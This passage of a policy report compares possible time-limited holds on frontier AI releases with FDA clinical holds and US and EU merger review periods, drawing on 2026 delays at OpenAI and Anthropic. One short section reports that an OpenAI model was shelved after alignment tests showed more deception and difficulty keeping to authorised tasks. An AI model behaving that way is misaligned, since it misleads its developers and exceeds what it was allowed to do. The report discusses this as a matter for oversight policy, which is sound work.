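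Representative Lori Trahan, then working on what became the FRONTIER Act, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said. When a bank gets a better model two weeks before its competitors, officials have, in effect, given it an advantage. Early access is easier to defend for operators of critical infrastructure, but the public could not check whether any of them were on the list.

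Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the Fable 5 restrictions but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He thought the Biden administration's AI proposals had been flawed and too complex, but predictable enough for companies to plan around.

### Delays that the companies chose

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any known government request. It had planned to release the model in October. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and had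 trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that a developer can resist release-date pressure, because OpenAI stopped the launch the day before its developer conference, when a new model would have been most welcome. The company is not known to have set an end date, and it alone could decide when the model was good enough. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If a developer replaces a model during a time-limited hold, somebody has to decide whether the new model starts a new review or gets credit for the days already served.

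#### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first big stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. In his essay, Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and said that no incident or suspected incident had caused it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

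Some reporters, including Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described this as a delayed release. But Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and it had announced no end date for that pause. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

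Delaying training guards against dangers that a hold on release does not, because a finished model can be stolen or can misbehave inside the company even if no customer ever uses it. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, so Anthropic had to judge its own readiness instead.

The January date also differs from the end of a time-limited hold, when the developer can go ahead by default. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, so the default is to keep waiting. But Anthropic itself decides whether it is satisfied, and no outsider could stop it from starting early.

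Some readers of StanislavKrym's post doubted that the pause was real. One, Archimedes, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, pointed to costs that would be odd for a sham, such as moving many researchers from building models to safety work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff were moving, including some of the most senior leads. That suggests Anthropic was serious about the safety work, but it doesn't show that the schedule would otherwise have been faster. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access", may be better placed to judge, though they are not known to have any power over the release date.

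Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence about release-date pressure, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

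Anthropic also adopted something closer to a true waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment, said the period might get longer, and proposed perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models across the industry. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees the delay as a first step towards preventing AI systems from building better versions of themselves without human guidance.

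Amodei suggested that the law either limit the computing power used for AI research or block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. He preferred blocking because it rewards developers for making their models safer, and he thought Congress could let a federal centre decide when a pause was warranted. The pause would have no fixed length and would end once the safeguards were adequate.

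### What the four cases leave open

These cases show which rules were missing in 2026. No rule required Commerce to give detailed reasons when it stopped Fable 5, or to say what would end the restriction. Nobody had settled when the review of GPT-5.6 began, or published the grounds for giving some customers early access. OpenAI and Anthropic could each end their own delays without asking anyone outside the company.

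The two government restrictions had no time limit, yet both ended in under three weeks, well inside the 45 days that the FRONTIER Act would allow for a provisional order. A fixed period might have tempted officials to use all of it. But Anthropic and OpenAI are large companies whose executives could negotiate directly with the administration. A smaller developer with the same problem might have waited months for a meeting.

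The cases can't settle that argument, because none of them had a fixed deadline to compare the others with. They also differ in almost every other way that matters, including the stage at which the delay began and who could end it. Nobody knows whether attackers would have used Fable 5 if it had stayed online, or what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if customers had had access to it. These are only the delays that became public. OpenAI's safety committee has asked for others whose dates and reasons remain unknown.

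The restrictions ended when officials were ready to allow the models' release, and the public does not know how much of the 13 and 18 days was spent on testing and how much on bargaining. Legislators therefore cannot tell from these figures how long a review needs.

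## The FDA's 30-day review and the clinical hold

Since 1987, the FDA has had written rules for stopping drug trials. They settle much that was left open in the Fable 5 case, including when officials must act, which reasons they may use and how a company gets the restriction lifted. The rules give the FDA 30 days to object before a trial begins, but a clinical hold has no end date. An AI release hold that expired automatically would therefore depart from the drug rules.

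### The first 30 days

A drug company first files an investigational new drug application, or IND, which describes how the company makes the drug, what the animal studies found and how the trial will run. University researchers file INDs too, and the rules call any applicant a sponsor. FDA specialists in manufacturing, toxicology and medicine then review the application.

Under section 312.40 of the drug regulations, an IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a hold. The FDA can also let the trial begin sooner. It must tell the sponsor in writing which day it received the application, so the two sides can't count from different dates, as could have happened with GPT-5.6.

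If the FDA does not respond within 30 days, the trial may begin, but section 312.42 lets the agency suspend it later on the same grounds that would have justified stopping it from starting. A reviewer with slight doubts on day 29 can therefore let the trial begin and watch the early results. The 45-day cut-off in the FRONTIER Act would leave the Secretary of Commerce less able to act later, which would be a reason to issue a final order as a precaution.

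Reviewers may also send the sponsor comments and questions without imposing a hold. Section 312.41 makes these advisory, so the sponsor can ignore them and start the trial on day 31.

Even if the FDA raises no objection, a trial cannot start until an institutional review board approves the plan. This is an ethics committee that may sit in a university, a hospital or an independent company, and it can demand changes or refuse. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US health department's plan for speeding up early trials, says that board approval, contract negotiations and other steps can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols. That delay is a real drawback, but requiring board approval also means that no trial goes ahead merely because a busy FDA reviewer missed a deadline, whereas an AI model released by default might have had no outside approval.

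### What counts as a reason

Phase 1 trials give a drug to a small number of people, mainly to check its safety. The FDA can hold one if participants would face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". It can also do so if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure telling them about the drug is misleading or incomplete, or if the application lacks the information needed to assess the risks. Finally, it can hold trials for life-threatening diseases that exclude men or women because the drug might harm their fertility or future children.

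Phase 2 and 3 trials are larger and test whether the drug works. All the Phase 1 grounds apply to them, and the FDA can also hold a trial whose plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". A badly designed later-phase trial would expose many people to a drug without answering the intended question.

The FDA has further grounds for stopping trials that lack a proper comparison group. It can stop one that draws patients away from a better study, or one whose drug looks worse than another available to the same patients. These grounds would be hard to apply to AI. A committee that held back a model because a competitor's looked better would be favoring one company over another in the market.

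Of the FDA's grounds for a clinical hold, missing information applies best to AI releases. The FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision*, an older handbook entry, explains that the agency uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study avoids unreasonable risk, so the reviewer doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. An AI tester with an unexplained score could meet this standard by showing that the developer's results don't establish whether releasing the model avoids unreasonable risk.

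Such a low bar also makes it easier to stop trials for poor reasons. Sponsors saw this risk early. When the FDA proposed the 1987 rules, a number of comments objected to the criteria and procedure for imposing a hold, according to the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. The current rules require staff to try to resolve a problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk.

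### Full and partial holds

A full hold stops all clinical work under an application, while a partial hold stops only some of it, such as one of several trial plans. If a trial has already begun, the sponsor cannot give the drug to new participants, and current patients should come off it unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), a guide for sponsors, adds that the FDA may allow this when the likely benefit of continuing outweighs the risk.

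Partial holds are practical here because the investigators know who every participant is, whereas Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

The FDA can impose a clinical hold on little evidence. In January 2026, BioWorld reported that the agency had placed two Regenxbio gene therapies on hold after a preliminary analysis of one brain tumour in one participant. A single case can't establish that a therapy causes tumours. The FDA imposed the hold even though it was close to its deadline for deciding whether Regenxbio could sell one of the two therapies, RGX-121.

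### Getting a hold lifted

The official who runs the relevant review division usually orders the hold, and can do so by telephone. The order must identify the trials it covers and briefly give the reason. The FDA must then send a full written explanation within 30 days. The Commerce Department had no similar duty to explain itself when it sent Anthropic a letter without details.

The sponsor then has to address every problem the FDA listed, in what the rules call a complete response. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples of such problems. The drug might contain impurities that nobody has assessed, the animal studies might not support the planned dose, or the sponsor might plan to dose everyone on the same day with a drug that could cause a sudden reaction. Some problems can be fixed with an afternoon of redrafting, but others require a new animal study.

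The FDA has 30 days after receiving a complete response to lift the hold or explain in writing why the hold remains. Congress created this duty in the Modernization Act, and the FDA wrote it into the regulations in 1998. The regulation also bars a sponsor from proceeding until the FDA has told it that the hold is over, even if the 30 days have passed.

Suppose the FDA receives an application on 1 March and telephones the sponsor on 29 March to impose a hold. It must explain the hold in writing by 28 April. The sponsor runs another animal study and sends its complete response on 1 August, so the FDA must reply by 31 August. If the FDA is late, the sponsor can legitimately complain but still cannot start the trial. If the FDA replies on time that one answer is inadequate, the sponsor has to respond again, and the FDA gets another 30 days to review the new response.

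| Step | Time limit | If the time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews a new application | 30 days from receipt | The trial may begin |
| FDA explains a hold in writing | 30 days from the hold | The hold continues |
| Sponsor answers the problems | None | The hold continues, and after a year the FDA may make the application inactive |
| FDA replies to a complete response | 30 days from receipt | The hold continues |
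| Sponsor answers a proposal to terminate | 30 days from notice | The FDA terminates the application |

The FDA's silence helps the sponsor only during the initial 30-day review, when the trial can begin if the agency doesn't object in time. After a hold, the sponsor must fix the problem or persuade the FDA that there isn't one. The drawback is that the agency faces no direct penalty for being slow or stubborn. A sponsor can ask for reconsideration, but the trial stays on hold in the meantime.

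To restart an inactive application, the sponsor must file a new plan and may then have to wait another 30 days. The FDA can terminate an application under section 312.44 if it has been inactive for five years. The agency must normally propose the termination in writing and consider the sponsor's reply. If it rejects the reply, the sponsor has ten days to ask for a hearing. The director of one of the FDA's centres can end a trial at once and offer the hearing afterwards, but only if the trial poses an "immediate and substantial danger". A division head can pause a trial quickly, but ending it permanently generally takes longer and gives the sponsor more chances to respond.

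### How often the FDA uses holds, and how long they last

The best figures come from FDA staff who analysed all 1,410 first-time applications that the agency's drug centre received in fiscal 2013. The FDA placed 125 of them, or 8.9%, on clinical hold within the first 30 days. The other 91% could go ahead on schedule, so for most sponsors the review meant a one-month wait that they could plan for.

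Clinical problems contributed to 67 of the holds, manufacturing or product quality to 60 and animal toxicology to 39. Many applications had more than one kind of problem. In 62 of the 67 clinical cases, the trial plan lacked safeguards, such as a rule for when to stop giving the drug to a patient who reacts badly, and only five involved a known danger that the sponsor had not dealt with. Seven applications arrived with most or all of the manufacturing section missing. The FDA mostly used holds to make sponsors supply information and precautions that should have been in their applications.

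The FDA released 64 of the 125 held applications within a year. Their holds lasted a median of 111 days and ranged from 32 to 341. That median understates the typical wait because it leaves out the 61 applications that were not released within the year, including any that their sponsors withdrew.

None of the 64 sponsors satisfied the FDA within 30 days. Had holds lapsed automatically then, all of these trials could have started before the agency was satisfied. AI developers may be able to fix problems faster, since retraining a safeguard doesn't require waiting for the results of animal toxicity studies. Anthropic did it in under three weeks. Still, the drug figures are a reason not to limit holds to 30 days merely because the FDA's review takes that long.

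Later studies covered narrower groups of drugs. Of 39 holds on cancer drugs that became public between 2016 and 2021, 29 concerned toxic effects and took a median of 74 days to resolve. Clinical Leader (2024) cites a study of 33 holds on cell and gene therapies between 2020 and 2022. The FDA lifted about 80% of them, after 6.2 months on average, though some lasted over 19 months. These times include 30 days for the FDA to send its comments and 30 more to review the sponsor's response. By that count, the sponsors' own work took about four of the 6.2 months, and a faster regulator could have saved at most two months.

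The latest published totals are for 2022. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* reports 380 holds by the drug centre in that fiscal year, the most in 12 years. Holds on gene and cell therapies, which a different centre reviews, fell to 70 in calendar 2022, down 52% from 2018. The Wall Street Journal, in a review excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023), counted 747 holds across the whole agency in 2022 by mid-December. It found an average of 664 a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 in the previous five years.

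These totals include holds on trials already under way, so they can't be compared with the 125. They also don't show that the FDA became stricter, because the number of trials was growing too. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reports that applications to the FDA's cell and gene therapy office rose from under 400 in 2014 to 666 in 2020.

Outsiders know little about individual holds. Confidentiality rules stop the FDA from discussing the faults in a particular application, so news of a hold usually comes from the sponsor, often because securities law requires the sponsor to tell investors. An AI rule that copied this secrecy would let a committee and a developer settle a problem without revealing trade secrets or attack methods, but it would also hide weak reasons for imposing or lifting a hold.

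### A trial is not a launch

An IND lets a company test its drug in a trial with a limited number of participants, who have agreed to take part and whose doctors watch for harm. If something goes badly wrong, the company must report it to the FDA, which can suspend the trial. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA expressly approves it.

GPT-5.6's limited preview resembled a drug trial, and its general release resembled the start of sales. A rule modeled on drug law could let a developer begin a small preview after 30 days unless the committee objected, and require the committee's explicit approval before general release. That would be stricter than a time-limited hold on every release, but closer to what the FDA does.

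Even an AI preview is less like a drug trial than it seems. In a drug trial, the people at risk are mostly the participants, who have consented. A customer in an AI preview might use the model to attack the computers of someone who hasn't consented. Limiting the number of customers helps only if the developer knows who they are and can see what they do. When the FDA terminates an IND, the sponsor has to recall its unused drug supplies. A developer can't recall published weights, so an open-weight model may have no stage that corresponds to a trial.

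### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Most people who propose an FDA for AI are thinking of how the FDA approves drugs for sale. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said that the administration was considering a process in which developers would release models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). That process would be a licence. An IND sponsor only has to show that the risks of testing its drug in people are reasonable, because it can't prove the drug safe before anyone has taken it.

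The administration dropped the idea within weeks, according to Görgen (2026) in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, but it still had support outside the White House. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, whose early work helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system, according to Shibu (2026) in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that such a regulator would probably punish companies the government disliked. It accuses the FDA of putting drugs through extra reviews for political reasons, and thinks the danger is greater for AI because people use it to produce speech. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also distrusts a regulator under White House control, and would rather have independent bodies set standards and audit developers.

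The risk of retaliation is serious, but it exists even without an agency, as the Fable 5 order showed. The FDA's hold procedure would have made that order easier to challenge, because officials would have had to choose a listed ground, explain it within 30 days and answer Anthropic's reply within 30 more. A determined official could still find a pretext, especially when "insufficient information" is a valid ground. Gadinis's independent standards would make this harder, because somebody outside the government would have defined what information is sufficient.

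### What a developer would have to file

The FDA can hold a trial for missing information because its regulations list what an application must contain. AI has no equivalent list, so a reviewer can always ask for another test, and the developer can object that it was never told the test was necessary. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises this problem with a related proposal that would require laboratories to evaluate internal models before using them to build new ones. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough.

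Academic papers such as Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* have discussed the FDA comparison. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for mandatory approval, borrows mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Under this proposal, a developer would need permission before training a large model. During training, the regulator would write requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before allowing release.

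Because the two sides would agree on the list months before launch, neither could easily change the terms in the last week. But *Certified Safe* names five main obstacles to its own plan, which include writing a complete list and designing experiments that reliably test each item. A regulator that negotiated a new list for every model could also ask less of the companies with the best negotiators.

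A common scale would reduce that risk. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have six months to publish them, which is a short time given that experts still disagree about what a test result means.

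The government already has part of such a scale. Just Security argues that the June 2026 order creates the kind of benchmark a mandatory review would need, even though it "slams the door" on an FDA for AI. But the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, and a company can't easily prepare a complete application for a classified test.

HHS concedes that the FDA has historically not made clear what it needs before a first trial in humans, so sponsors guess, and often run months of unnecessary studies to be safe. Sponsors can ask for a meeting with the FDA before they file, and on average 380 days pass between that request and the application. The 30-day review is short partly because so much of the work comes before it. An AI developer that finishes a model in June and wants to launch in July would have to fit the preparation and the review into the same few weeks, unless the committee started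 work during training.

The FDA is now trying to do more of its review before the 30 days begin. Under a pilot programme proposed in June 2026, outside research institutions would help sponsors prepare their applications, and FDA staff would comment on each part of the file as it was ready. The 30 days would start only when the last part arrived. The FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) suggests that some sponsors might then get clearance early, and that the agency might need fewer holds. *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (Wicks, 2026) reports that officials intend to "stay true" to the advice they give during this process, though such advice normally doesn't bind them. The FDA (2026) announced the final design on 15 September and began taking applications.

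After the pilot, the FDA expects sponsors to pay the outside institutions directly, much as AI developers would choose their own evaluators under Anthropic's draft bill. The FDA asked for advice on keeping such reviewers objective. It also limited the damage a lenient reviewer could do, because the institutions only advise the FDA, which alone decides whether to impose a hold.

For AI, a committee could start with a short list of requirements and add to it later. It might ask for test results on the exact version the developer plans to release, an account of how hard testers tried to break the safeguards, and the names or types of customers who would get access. Given the 2013 holds, it might also ask for a stopping rule, in which the developer states before launch what evidence would make it withdraw the model. A reviewer can check in an afternoon whether such a document exists, even when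 nobody agrees on how dangerous the model is.

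## Merger waiting periods and the second request

A clinical hold has no time limit and lasts until the FDA is satisfied. US merger law also makes companies answer the government's questions before they can go ahead, but once they have answered, officials normally have 30 days to go to court or let the deal close. This older regime comes close to a time-limited hold, and its rules for dividing the time between companies and officials are the part most worth borrowing.

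Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act in 1976. Before then, companies often completed a merger before officials had time to study it. The government had to sue afterwards, and even when it could show the merger was illegal, courts were often unwilling to split the company up again, according to the *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department (DOJ).

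### Filing and the first 30 days

Both the buyer and the seller must file if the deal is large enough. The basic threshold rose to $126.4 million in February 2025, and for some deals above it, the size of the companies also matters. Both agencies receive every filing, but they agree on which one will investigate.

The wait usually starts when both agencies have complete filings from both companies. It lasts 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers to buy shares directly from shareholders for cash. In any tender offer, the wait starts when the agencies have the buyer's complete filing, so a target that opposes the takeover can't delay the start by refusing to file.

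Staff "bounce" an incomplete filing, and the waiting period does not start until the company fixes it. FTC's *Getting in Sync with HSR Timing Considerations* (2017) warns that even paying the filing fee late can delay the start. Under eCFR's *Part 803—Transmittal Rules*, a company that cannot supply something can instead explain what is missing, who has it and what it did to try to get it. An AI rule would need a similar provision, because a developer may be unable to run a test that the committee's form requires.

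If neither agency has requested more information by 11:59 pm on the last day of the waiting period, the companies may close the deal. The agencies don't send a letter to confirm this. The companies then have a year to close before they must file again.

Companies can also ask for early termination, which ends the wait sooner if both agencies agree. The agencies granted 861 of 1,133 requests for deals filed in fiscal 2020, five of 1,345 for 2022, none for 2023, and 265 of 911 for 2025. They had full discretion over these requests. A developer could not safely plan a launch around early termination unless the rule set out when the committee had to grant it.

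#### The fight over the form

How much officials can learn in 30 days depends on what companies must file. In February 2025 the agencies introduced a much longer form, arguing that the old one, nearly 50 years old, gave them too little information about modern mergers. By the FTC's account, the new form more than tripled the time and expense of filing. On 12 February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck it down because the FTC had not shown that it was "necessary and appropriate", as the Act requires (National Law Review, *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form*, 2026).

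An appeals court refused on 19 March to keep the new form in force while it considered the case. Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay* (2026) reports that companies can therefore use the old form again, though the FTC still accepts the new one. The appeal was still pending when the agencies issued their annual report in mid-2026. The agencies had also asked the public how to improve the form, and in August Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026) advised companies to watch for another attempt to revise it.

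If an AI rule starts with a short list of required tests and relies on officials to lengthen it, a developer could challenge each addition in court, and the regulator would have to show that the extra work was worth its cost. Legislators who want the list to grow as testing improves should write that into the statute.

### The second request

If the investigating agency still has concerns near the end of the first wait, it can issue a second request, which may take millions of documents to answer. The waiting period pauses while the companies gather them. When both companies have "substantially complied", a second wait of 30 days begins. In a cash tender offer, the second wait is ten days, and only the buyer must comply for it to begin.

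Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, only a federal district court can extend the second waiting period. The court must generally do so if the agency shows that a company has not substantially complied.

Suppose two companies file on 1 June and receive a second request on 1 July. If they comply by 30 September, the second wait ends on 30 October. If they take until 30 November, it ends on 30 December. The agency gets 30 days with the full answer in both cases, so responding slowly only delays the companies' own merger. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, so a developer could gain by delaying its answers.

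Withholding information is also risky. A filing lapses after 18 months if a company hasn't answered the second request. If the response reveals a document that the company should have included at the start, the FTC can reject the original filing as long as the waiting period has not expired, according to JD Supra's *FTC Issues Three Important Reminders*. The companies then have to start over.

The waiting period depends on when someone decides that the company's response to the second request is complete. A company that has handed over three million documents will think it has done enough, while agency staff may want more. The Act requires each agency to appoint a senior official who isn't directly responsible for reviewing the case to hear complaints that a request is too burdensome or that the company has already complied.

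The waiting period can also outlast the concern that caused it. Petrizzi and Johnson, writing as FTC staff, describe cases in which the agency decides early that a deal is harmless, but the companies still cannot close because they haven't finished responding to the second request. A committee that is no longer concerned about an AI model should have to lift its hold promptly, even if some paperwork is outstanding.

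### Withdrawing and refiling

Reviewers sometimes reach day 30 needing only another week or two, but the Act doesn't let them take that extra time. In a 2014 post, the FTC described the choice at that point as thumbs up or thumbs down. Staff must either let the deal proceed or issue a second request, which might delay it for months.

The buyer can give the agency more time by withdrawing its filing and resubmitting it within two business days, which starts a new 30-day wait without a new fee. It can do this only once, before a second request is issued, and only if the deal has not materially changed. The seller cannot use this procedure, according to the FTC's *Withdraw and refile procedures tip sheet* (2025). The FTC reports that the extra month has sometimes shown a second request to be unnecessary and can otherwise narrow the request, but it promises nothing in return for refiling. Companies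 also refile with CFIUS, under that committee's own rules.

Buyers volunteer for this delay because the alternative is usually worse. An AI committee whose only power was a single 30-day hold could not threaten anything worse, so a developer would have little reason to offer it another month, even if both sides agreed that the review was nearly done.

### Timing agreements

The second 30-day wait has a similar weakness, since few teams can read millions of documents and prepare a lawsuit in a month. The agencies therefore use timing agreements, in which the companies promise not to close the merger until some time after the Act would let them.

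The FTC's standard agreement calls for companies to wait 60 to 90 days after they comply with the second request, a benchmark that the FTC says complicated cases may exceed. DOJ's *Model Timing Agreement* (2026), published in July, sets the wait at 60 days, down from 90 in the department's previous version. The statutory wait still ends 30 days after compliance, and companies wait longer only because they have agreed to.

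In exchange, the companies usually have less to hand over. The agency may agree to search fewer employees' files or question fewer executives. DOJ's *Justice Department Resumes Targeted HSR Merger Review Process* (2026) also offers a faster route, in which the companies first produce the material most likely to settle the matter. Senior officials offer a meeting within 21 days of receiving it, and within another 14 days the department says whether it will close the investigation, narrow it or continue. The law firm Morrison & Foerster (2026) notes that these 35 days begin only when both companies have certified that the first batch is complete. It suggests that companies consider continuing to work on the full request in the meantime, in case the investigation continues.

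The companies also agree that if the department sues, they will not close the merger until the tenth day after judgment, so the government does not have to ask a judge for an emergency order.

If companies refuse to sign, the agency will prepare as though it must be in court within 30 days of compliance and will be less willing to discuss a settlement, according to National Law Review. Even so, Morrison & Foerster report that before the July change, these agreements had become so burdensome to negotiate that more and more companies skipped them, answered the second request in full and held the agency to its 30 days. Voluntary extra time is therefore less dependable than a period set by law, because it lasts only while companies think the bargain is worth it.

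An AI rule could copy almost directly the department's new procedure for handling gaps in a company's answer. Under the new agreement, staff have 20 days after the company certifies compliance to point out a gap. The company then has five days to fix or dispute it, and the department has seven more to issue a formal notice. If the department misses that deadline, it loses the right to treat the gap as non-compliance. If it first notices the gap after day 20, the company must still supply the missing material, but the closing date does not change. If the company corrects a gap after a formal notice, however, the 60 days restart.

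A hold on a model release would run longer if the developer handed over its test logs late, but not if the committee was late to notice that they were missing.

### How many deals, and how long

In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), companies reported 2,006 deals. The agencies issued second requests in 41 of them, or 2.1% of the 1,944 where they had the power to do so. Over the past ten years, that share has stayed between 1.6% and 3.0%. The agencies issued second requests much more often for the largest deals, including four of the 19 worth over $10 billion.

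Nearly 98% of deals faced at most the first waiting period and perhaps some informal questions. The agencies opened at least an initial investigation in 9.7% of cases. The FDA's 8.9% rate of holds on new drug applications was about four times the rate of second requests, but the two rates measure different things, since every first trial of a drug carries some physical risk and a merger can be routine.

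The few deals that get a second request take far longer than the statutory periods suggest. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) puts the average at 9.1 months for investigations that ended in the first half of 2026, down from over 12 months in 2025 but up from under eight before 2015. DealLawyers.com's *Antitrust* (2026) reports that another law firm, Dechert, found a similar pattern, with significant investigations averaging a record 12.3 months in 2025 and 10.8 months for those that ended in the first quarter of 2026.

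These figures come from law firms and cover a small number of cases that became public. Akin's breakdown of outcomes for the first half of 2026 covers only 16 cases. But the gap between the statutory waits and the actual time is too wide to be explained by the sample. The two statutory waits add up to about two months, and the other seven months are spent preparing the filing, answering the second request and waiting under timing agreements. A difficult case under merger law's "30 days plus 30 days" rule therefore takes most of a year, which matters to anyone borrowing the rule for AI.

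The agencies let 14 of the 16 deals go ahead, seven of them after a settlement, and the companies abandoned the other two. A settlement typically requires the companies to sell part of the business. The equivalent for an AI model would be a release with an added safeguard or to a narrower set of customers.

### When the wait runs out

The Act expressly preserves the agencies' right to sue at any time after the waiting period expires, even after the companies have merged, and expiry does not mean the agencies have found the deal legal. But expiry does end the automatic freeze, so from then on only a promise by the companies or a court order keeps the deal from closing.

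To stop a merger before it closes, the agency usually asks a federal court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that keeps the companies apart while the case continues. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' plan to buy JenaValve. The two companies were running the only clinical trials of a device for a potentially fatal heart condition. The FTC won its injunction after a multi-day hearing, and the companies abandoned the deal. The FTC lost a case against the investment firm GTCR, which wanted to buy Surmodics, a maker of coatings for medical devices, but the agencies say the lawsuit prompted the companies to sell part of GTCR's competing business.

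The FTC has also been able to bring cases before its in-house judges, but in September 2026 it was moving to challenge mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

Companies that close a merger before the waiting period ends face a fine of up to $53,088 a day at the fiscal 2025 rate, or about $1.6 million for a month, which is trivial relative to a billion-dollar merger. Some companies would presumably pay the fines if they were the only deterrent. But closing early also risks a government lawsuit over the merger, which lenders and shareholders tend to dislike.

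Buyers can also be fined for taking control of a company before they formally own it, which lawyers call gun jumping. Verdun Oil agreed to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion. According to the FTC, EP let Verdun and a sister company run significant parts of its daily business during the waiting period. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, or 0.4% of the purchase price.

A developer could commit the AI version of gun jumping by calling its launch a "preview" or an "extended test" and giving the model to thousands of customers on day 3 of the wait. It could also use the model inside its own business, which a hold on release might not cover. The rule would have to specify which uses are forbidden during the wait, and probably how many outsiders may try the model in that time.

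Dishonest filers can also face penalties. Amedisys, a home health company, agreed to pay $1.1 million after DOJ accused it of falsely certifying that it had fully answered DOJ's requests. DOJ is also suing the investment firm KKR, alleging that it altered and withheld documents and sometimes did not file at all. DOJ puts the maximum penalty at over $650 million, so daily fines can become serious when there are many violations.

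### The European clock

The European Union gives its officials more power over mergers than the United States does, but missing a deadline has more serious consequences for them. Under the EU Merger Regulation of 2004, companies with large enough sales must notify the European Commission of a merger and may not complete it until the Commission clears it. The Commission can prohibit a merger without going to court, though the companies can appeal.

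The first phase lasts 25 working days, or about five weeks. It grows to 35 if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to take over the case. If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of 90 working days. Concessions offered on or after day 55 of that phase add 15 days, and the companies can request or agree to as many as 20 more. The longest ordinary second phase is therefore 125 working days, or roughly six months.

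Adding time for a late concession is sensible because officials need to check whether it solves the problem. A developer under a 30-day hold might present a retrained safeguard on day 28, and without a similar rule, the committee would have two days to test it.

The European Commission can stop the clock on a merger review when a company's own conduct has forced it to demand information by formal decision or order an inspection. The clock resumes once the company has corrected the problem. Ordinary questions do not stop it. These grounds are narrower than in the United States, where every second request stops the clock.

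If the Commission still misses its deadline, Article 10(6), a deemed approval rule, treats the deal as cleared. The companies then have a legal clearance without written reasons, and the Commission can no longer prohibit the deal through the normal review.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block the deal | A court, at an agency's request | The Commission |
| First period | 30 days | 25 working days, or 35 |
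| Second period | 30 days after the companies comply | 90 working days, up to 125 |
| What stops the clock | Any second request | A company's failure to supply information |
| If officials do nothing | The companies may close, and the agencies may still sue | The law treats the deal as cleared |
| Maximum fine for closing early | $53,088 a day (2025) | 10% of worldwide turnover |

The difference in penalties, shown in the last row, matters for AI. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales would risk a fine of up to $5 billion under the European formula. Under the American formula, daily fines would take more than 250 years to reach that sum.

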